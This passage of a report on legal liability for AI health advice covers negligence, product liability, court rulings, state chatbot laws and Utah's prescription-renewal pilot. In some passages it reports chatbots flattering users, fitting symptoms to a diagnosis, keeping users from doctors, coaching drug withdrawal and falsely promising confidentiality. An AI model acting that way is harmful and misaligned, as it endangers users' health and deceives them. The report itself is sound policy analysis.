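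OpenAI's point that the models are gone is relevant to the risk today, but not to what happened to these users. Newer models do better in many tests, but few of those tests resemble the way Winters and Wan used ChatGPT. In the UK trial of personal advice, 0.09% of replies were potentially harmful. Even at that rate, someone who sent 1,500 messages a week would receive one or two such replies a week.

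The cases are most useful for showing how the problems combine. GPT-4o's reply about the numb thigh would have passed most safety tests. Eight months later, the same product had stored facts about Winters' faith, given him a diagnosis, and was interpreting each new symptom to fit that diagnosis. The religious language made the advice more persuasive, and the advice kept him away from people who might have recognised the clots.

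Researchers could turn such histories into better tests. With the family's permission, they could give a current model Wan's conversation up to one of the 158 questions, let it answer, and ask an epilepsy specialist to judge the reply. They could repeat this at other points, and with her earlier messages removed, to learn whether the long history makes the advice worse. This would show whether current models still make the same mistakes, though it wouldn't prove what caused her death.

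## Who is responsible when the advice causes harm

When an AI agent's health advice injures someone, the blame could fall on the company that trained the model, the company that runs the service, a clinician whose job was to check it, or a state that relaxed its rules. Each can blame the user, who made the final decision. Courts have so far ruled mainly on whether such claims may proceed, not on who must pay. Several US states now restrict AI therapy and companion chatbots. Whether a product falls under those laws, or under the rules for medical devices, depends largely on what its maker says it is for.

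### What each party controlled and knew

Suppose a woman asks an agent to renew her antidepressant. It asks whether she has had thoughts of ending her life. She has, but she is ashamed and answers no. The agent sends a 90-day prescription to her pharmacy, and a month later she survives a suicide attempt with lasting injuries.

| Party | What it controlled | What it could have known |
|---|---|---|
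| Model developer | The model's training and testing, and the uses its terms allow | How often the model misses a crisis in tests |
| Company offering the service | The questions, the records the agent opens, the length of the prescription | Her answers, her pharmacy history, other patients' complaints |
| Supervising clinician | Whether to approve the renewal, if the review comes first | What the company shows them |
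| Regulator that waived a rule | The conditions of the pilot and whether it continues | Monthly figures and a sample of cases |
| Patient | What she disclosed and whether she asked for a clinician | How she felt, but not how the agent worked |

The company offering the service had the most control. It could have required the agent to check her hospital records or limit the prescription to 30 days. The developer knew how its model performed in general but probably knew nothing about her. With ChatGPT, OpenAI is both the developer and the company offering the service, so it can't shift the blame to a separate developer.

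The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office can relax a rule only if the agency regulating the field agrees. The Utah Department of Commerce's reply to the medical board, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), adds that several medical professionals had reviewed the Doctronic pilot before launch and that the office could change or cancel it.

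Only the woman knew she was having suicidal thoughts. But people often hide such thoughts, and a company that renews psychiatric drugs has to expect some of its patients to do so.

### What an injured person has to prove

In a negligence claim, someone harmed by the advice would have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused their injuries. Courts judge a doctor against other competent doctors, but it isn't clear whether they would hold an AI company to the same standard. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the health law scholar Michelle Mello said that courts had not worked this out, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

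Outside medicine, American courts sometimes weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. Under a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, leaving out a precaution is careless when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the chance of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose that phoning every patient before a renewal would cost $20 a call and prevent one death in every 100,000 renewals. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, each call prevents $100 of expected harm, so not phoning would be careless. If the calls prevented only one death in a million renewals, each would prevent $10 of harm, and not phoning would be reasonable. The company is much better placed than the patient to find out which figure is closer to the truth.

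A product liability claim does not usually require proof of carelessness. The claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, often by pointing to a safer design the company could have used. Pulipaka and colleagues made GPT-6 Astra much less sycophantic, and hardly any colder, just by changing its instructions. A claimant could use a result like that to argue that a safer design was available and cheap.

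Product liability law developed around physical goods, so a claimant must first persuade the court that a chatbot is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida partly accepted this argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, the judge treated the Character.AI app as a product for defects in its design, but not for defects in the ideas or expressions within it.

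The line between design and expression is hard to draw for health advice. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design, while a sentence telling a man he can wait for his colonoscopy looks like expression. But if the developer's training made the model agreeable, that sentence is also a result of the design. The law professor Eric Goldman makes a similar argument in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calling the distinction illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. He concludes that courts should not treat online services as products.

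A plaintiff claiming failure to warn must prove that the company knew or should have known of a danger, did not warn about it properly, and could have prevented the harm with a better warning. ChatGPT gave Scott Winters, the pastor with blood clots, several early reminders to see a doctor, and OpenAI could call those a warning. His lawyers could answer that being told to see a doctor is not a warning that the safeguards may weaken in long conversations. OpenAI publicly acknowledged that weakness in August 2025, six weeks after he collapsed, so the important question is when the company learned of it.

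Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of Bowen Wan, who died after stopping her epilepsy drug, also allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence when it designed her schedule for reducing the dose. Licensing boards and prosecutors usually enforce licensing laws, but a family can cite a breach to support a negligence claim. The parents would have to show that the chatbot went beyond general information, such as how the drug works. A list of doses and dates for one woman looks much more like treatment. They would still have to prove that the schedule caused her death, because the lack of a licence does not show that the advice was harmful.

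### The main defences

OpenAI usually replies that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care. A disclaimer is more convincing when the product behaves accordingly. Hengesbach and Winters (2026) tested five popular "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters on Character.AI for *No license required*, a report for the consumer groups U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America. Character.AI's terms forbid characters that give medical advice, but two of the five eventually supported a test user in coming off antidepressants and wrote personal plans for doing so. One of those two also encouraged the user to disregard their doctor. All five claimed that the conversation was confidential, although the company's policies allow it to share users' data. Five conversations can't show how often this happens, but they do show that the terms may be a poor guide to how the product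 behaves.

A company can also disclaim liability in its terms, but courts don't always enforce such clauses in medicine. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's supreme court refused to enforce a hospital form in which a patient had given up the right to sue for negligence, partly because patients in need of care can't bargain. A company that renews prescriptions resembles that hospital more closely than a general chatbot does.

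Another defence is that the user made their own choice. In most of the US, a claimant's own fault reduces the payment. If a jury put the woman's losses at $1 million and her share of the fault at 40%, she would receive $600,000. At 60%, she would receive $400,000 in California but nothing in Utah, which bars claimants at least half to blame. A jury might not blame her much for hiding a symptom of the illness the service was treating.

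Cause is often the hardest thing to prove, because the claimant must show that the advice more likely than not made the difference. If someone's risk was r₀ without the advice and r₁ with it, the chance that the advice caused a given injury is roughly

(r₁ − r₀) / r₁

Suppose 2% of men with Winters' symptoms would develop a massive clot without the advice to stay in a recliner, and 3% would develop one with it. The advice would then account for one in three clots. A claimant with only these figures would lose, because the advice is the more likely cause only if it more than doubles the risk. Medical records could strengthen the case by showing when the clot formed.

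Courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, for which others were not liable, but made exceptions for hospitals and therapists who had taken on the patient's care. An online psychiatric clinic would find it hard to argue that it had not taken on the patient's care. The maker of a general chatbot has a better argument, at least until the user discloses a suicide plan.

In a lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI also told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument that it could not have foreseen the harm would be much weaker in Wan's case, since she described her seizures to ChatGPT as they happened.

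### How courts have ruled so far

*Garcia* is the most informative ruling, though it came before trial. The judge let the claims of negligence, product liability and failure to warn proceed. The judge reasoned that the companies had a duty of care because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that the judge dismissed only a claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, because the boy's mother had not properly alleged outrageous conduct.

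The judge also let the mother sue Google as the maker of a component, based on allegations that Google had built the underlying model and helped integrate it into the app. Google denied creating, designing or managing the app. Goldman fears that this reasoning could make any developer liable for whatever other companies build with its model. Such liability would give developers a strong reason to check how clinics use their models in health agents. It might also lead them to stop supplying small clinics, which could then be left with worse models.

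The companies argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covers a user's right to receive the chatbot's words. The judge was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage. Goldman thinks the judge was plainly wrong, because speech consists of words strung together. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeal court ruled on any of these points. The free speech defence remains in dispute. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that in October a widow told the court in the Florida State University litigation that the defence could not protect OpenAI.

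### State laws on AI therapy and companions

Five states have laws that deal directly with mental health chatbots, companion chatbots or false claims to be a clinician.

| State law and start date | What it covers | Main rule | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 452, May 2025 | Mental health chatbots | Disclose that the user is talking to AI; limit advertising and the sharing of health data | Fines of up to $2,500 per violation |
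| Nevada AB 406, July 2025 | AI offered as mental or behavioural health care | Do not offer AI as professional care or claim that it can provide it | Fines of up to $15,000 per violation |
| Illinois HB 1806, August 2025 | Therapy | Only licensed professionals may provide it, and AI may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients | Fines of up to $10,000 per violation |
| New York's AI companion law, November 2025 | Chatbots that simulate a continuing relationship | Have a protocol for suicidal users; remind users regularly that the chatbot is not human | Fines of up to $15,000 a day |
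| California SB 243, January 2026 | Companion chatbots | Have and publish a protocol for suicidal users; disclose AI where users might be misled | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| California AB 489, January 2026 | AI that communicates about health | Do not use titles or phrases that imply care from a licensed clinician | Licensing boards |

Illinois has the strictest law, which bars even licensed therapists from letting AI detect a client's emotions or mental state. An agent has to detect these before it can adapt its tone. But the ban may not cover a general chatbot that doesn't claim to offer therapy, although people confide in it just as they would in an app sold as a therapist.

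The laws also focus on mental health. None of them clearly covers a chatbot that tells a man with blood clots to stay in his recliner, unless it also poses as a doctor. A company can also have a crisis protocol that often fails. From July 2027, California will require companion chatbot operators to report how many times they referred users to crisis services, but that number won't include users whose crises they missed.

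### How the stated purpose decides which rules apply

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Under guidance it updated in January 2026, the agency generally does not regulate low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle. It judges a product's purpose mostly from the company's claims in labels and advertising.

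A chat program that talks people through breathing exercises probably counts as a wellness product if the company sells it as a way to unwind. If the company sells it as a treatment for panic disorder, it is a medical device and would normally need the FDA's permission before going on sale. The company could also offer it as part of a general assistant and state that it is not for diagnosis or treatment, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Health. Someone having a panic attack might get the same reply in each case.

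US law exempts some software that helps clinicians make decisions, provided they can check the reasons for its recommendations. That exemption doesn't cover software that directly advises patients, who are usually less able to spot a mistake.

Prescription renewals are harder to classify because states license doctors while the FDA regulates devices. Doctronic considers its agent part of the practice of medicine, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and its executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. A researcher argued in an interview with Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, that the agent meets the FDA's definition of a device. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, told IT Brief UK that the states might have authority because the agent acts as a practitioner, but that the FDA also has grounds to treat it as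 a device.

For now, the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). This gives Doctronic less security than formal approval would, because Utah can waive only its own rules and future FDA leaders could decide to intervene. A bill in Congress would change federal law to allow AI to prescribe.

The European Union also classifies software by its intended purpose. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an outside assessment, and the requirements are strictest where a mistake could cause death. The EU's AI Act adds duties for such devices, but most don't apply yet. The act's rules on emotion recognition cover biometric data such as faces and voices, so they don't apply to an agent that infers fear from typed words.

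A new EU product liability directive, which applies to products that go on sale from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court can presume either one once the claimant shows that it is likely. Someone harmed by an agent's advice may therefore have an easier case in the EU than in the United States, even with the same chat log as evidence.

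Whether software is regulated as a medical device in the UK also depends on its stated purpose. Under the UK regulator's 2025 guidance on mental health software, what the software does matters too. An app that only displays standard advice may not count as a device, while one that analyses a person's answers and tailors treatment to them probably does.

### Utah's waiver and Doctronic's insurance

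In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, Utah's licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for letting unlicensed software renew prescriptions for a list of drugs, including sertraline, fluoxetine and several other antidepressants. That commitment lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to another 12.

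The division also agreed not to discipline a clinician who only lends their name to a renewal and has no direct contact with the patient. A doctor who phoned the woman to ask how she was would be subject to the ordinary rules again. This may be sensible protection for someone who took no part in the decision, but it also means she can learn little from the name on the prescription about who decided to renew it.

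The state did not change patients' right to sue. The Utah Department of Commerce says its agreement with Legion Health doesn't change that right either. Doctronic accepted full responsibility for monitoring and operating the system, and agreed to protect the state's AI office and licensing division from the cost of claims. If the woman won, the company, its insurer or a clinician would therefore have to pay.

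Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for the system. This seems to conflict with co-founder Adam Oskowitz's promise to IT Brief UK that "we will take the risk". The company told Fortune it has a malpractice policy covering the AI. Such a policy can pay claims the company owes, up to its limit, but a patient may first have to persuade a court to set the disclaimer aside.

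### Whether anyone can fairly take the blame

Some philosophers argue that autonomous systems create a "responsibility gap". They hold that it is fair to blame someone for an outcome only if that person could have predicted and controlled it. Nobody, including the people who built it, can predict exactly what a learning system will do, so when it does harm, there may be nobody whom it is fair to blame. Bertina and Shakeri (2026), who work for an AI company, credit this idea to Andreas Matthias and apply it in *Irresponsible Counselors* to chatbots that give personal advice. They add that the user feels as if a counsellor understands them, while responsibility is spread among designers, providers, regulators and the user.

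The usual argument for holding deployers responsible is that they chose to take the risk. They can predict that some of the system's replies will be wrong, even if they can't predict which ones. If 1 in 500 renewal requests comes from someone hiding suicidal thoughts, a company that handles 100,000 requests a year will receive about 200 from such people. The company can know this before launch, just as a drug company knows that some patients will have a rare side effect.

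Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that the system didn't cause the injury or that someone else was at fault.

The woman who hid her suicidal thoughts is a difficult case for both arguments. No one at the company knew she was in danger, which seems to support the idea of a gap in responsibility. But a careful doctor who asked the same question and got the same answer might also have renewed the drug, and few people would blame the doctor. If nobody is to blame, that is because she hid her thoughts, and the agent's autonomy has little to do with it.

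The reply is also weaker than it seems, because choosing a risk is not always wrong. Refusing to renew antidepressants would harm people too. The company's responsibility depends on whether it did enough to reduce the risk. Suppose a hospital had treated the woman after a suicide attempt six weeks earlier, and the company had decided that its agent would not check hospital records. Or suppose she had answered "not more than usual" and the agent had recorded a "no". The company could not have predicted either event exactly, but it could have tested for both kinds of failure and planned for them.

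Legion's president, Arthur MacWaters, said in Constantin's report that a routine refill "should be seamless and nearly instantaneous". Speed helps a patient who is about to run out of tablets, but it also leaves less time to discover that a refill isn't routine, and the company chose that tradeoff, not the agent.

The gap argument is therefore a poor excuse for companies, but responsibility can be hard to assign in practice, because the developer, the company, the reviewer and the state may each have made a small, defensible decision that contributed to the harm. In *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 sources and found that agents that carry out several steps, use outside tools and keep a memory can make responsibility harder to assign. The woman may need years of care whether or not a court can decide who is responsible.

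### Proposals for making someone answerable

One proposal is to license AI agents much as states license doctors. PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* describes growing interest in this. A licensing board could test an agent before it treats anyone and suspend it if it proved dangerous. Unlike a doctor, an agent can change overnight, so the board would have to test each important update. The tests would also have to include patients who conceal things, or they would miss the danger in the woman's case.

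Mandatory insurance would help ensure that injured patients are compensated. Insurers might also reward safety by charging careful companies less, but this incentive works only if harm leads to claims. Suppose an agent causes one death in every 100,000 prescription renewals, and society values each death at $10 million. The expected harm is $100 per renewal, far more than the $4 that Doctronic charges. But if only one death in 100 led to a payment, and each payment was $1 million, the insurer's expected cost would be 10 cents per renewal. The premium would then give the company little reason to make the agent safer.

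Insurers are still learning how to price this risk. In October 2025, an executive at a malpractice insurer said in Medical Economics' *AI on Trial* that some insurers were adding special terms or cover for AI. The head of Testudo, a start-up that sells such cover, told S&P Global Market Intelligence that traditional insurers worry about "silently covering a risk that they don't really understand". A state could avoid some of these difficulties by setting up a compensation fund that pays without proof of fault. Utah's law already allows the state's AI agreements to include restitution for users, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

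Incident reporting would help others learn from failures, and it costs much less than reviewing every case. Doctronic already has to tell the state about any complaint or harmful outcome "of which Participant becomes aware". That condition is a serious weakness, because the company may never hear about a suicide attempt a month after a renewal. The state could find more cases by matching renewals with hospital and death records, with safeguards for privacy. Matching would be harder for general chatbots, since most have no verified record of who their users are.

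Hengesbach and Winters want lawmakers to require safety testing, make clear that chatbots are products under consumer protection law, and ban false claims about licences and privacy. These rules would apply to general chatbots as well as medical services, so they would do more for someone like Wan, who used an ordinary chatbot, than a licence required only for companies selling medical care.

Another option is to make a licensed clinician responsible for each agent. Patients would know whom to complain to, and a board could discipline the clinician. But the clinician could be blamed for software they didn't design and couldn't control, a position that the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". This would be fair only if the clinician could see the agent's failures, change its questions and switch it off without the company's permission. For the woman with the antidepressant,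 such a clinician might have insisted on a phone call, or on 30 days of tablets instead of 90.
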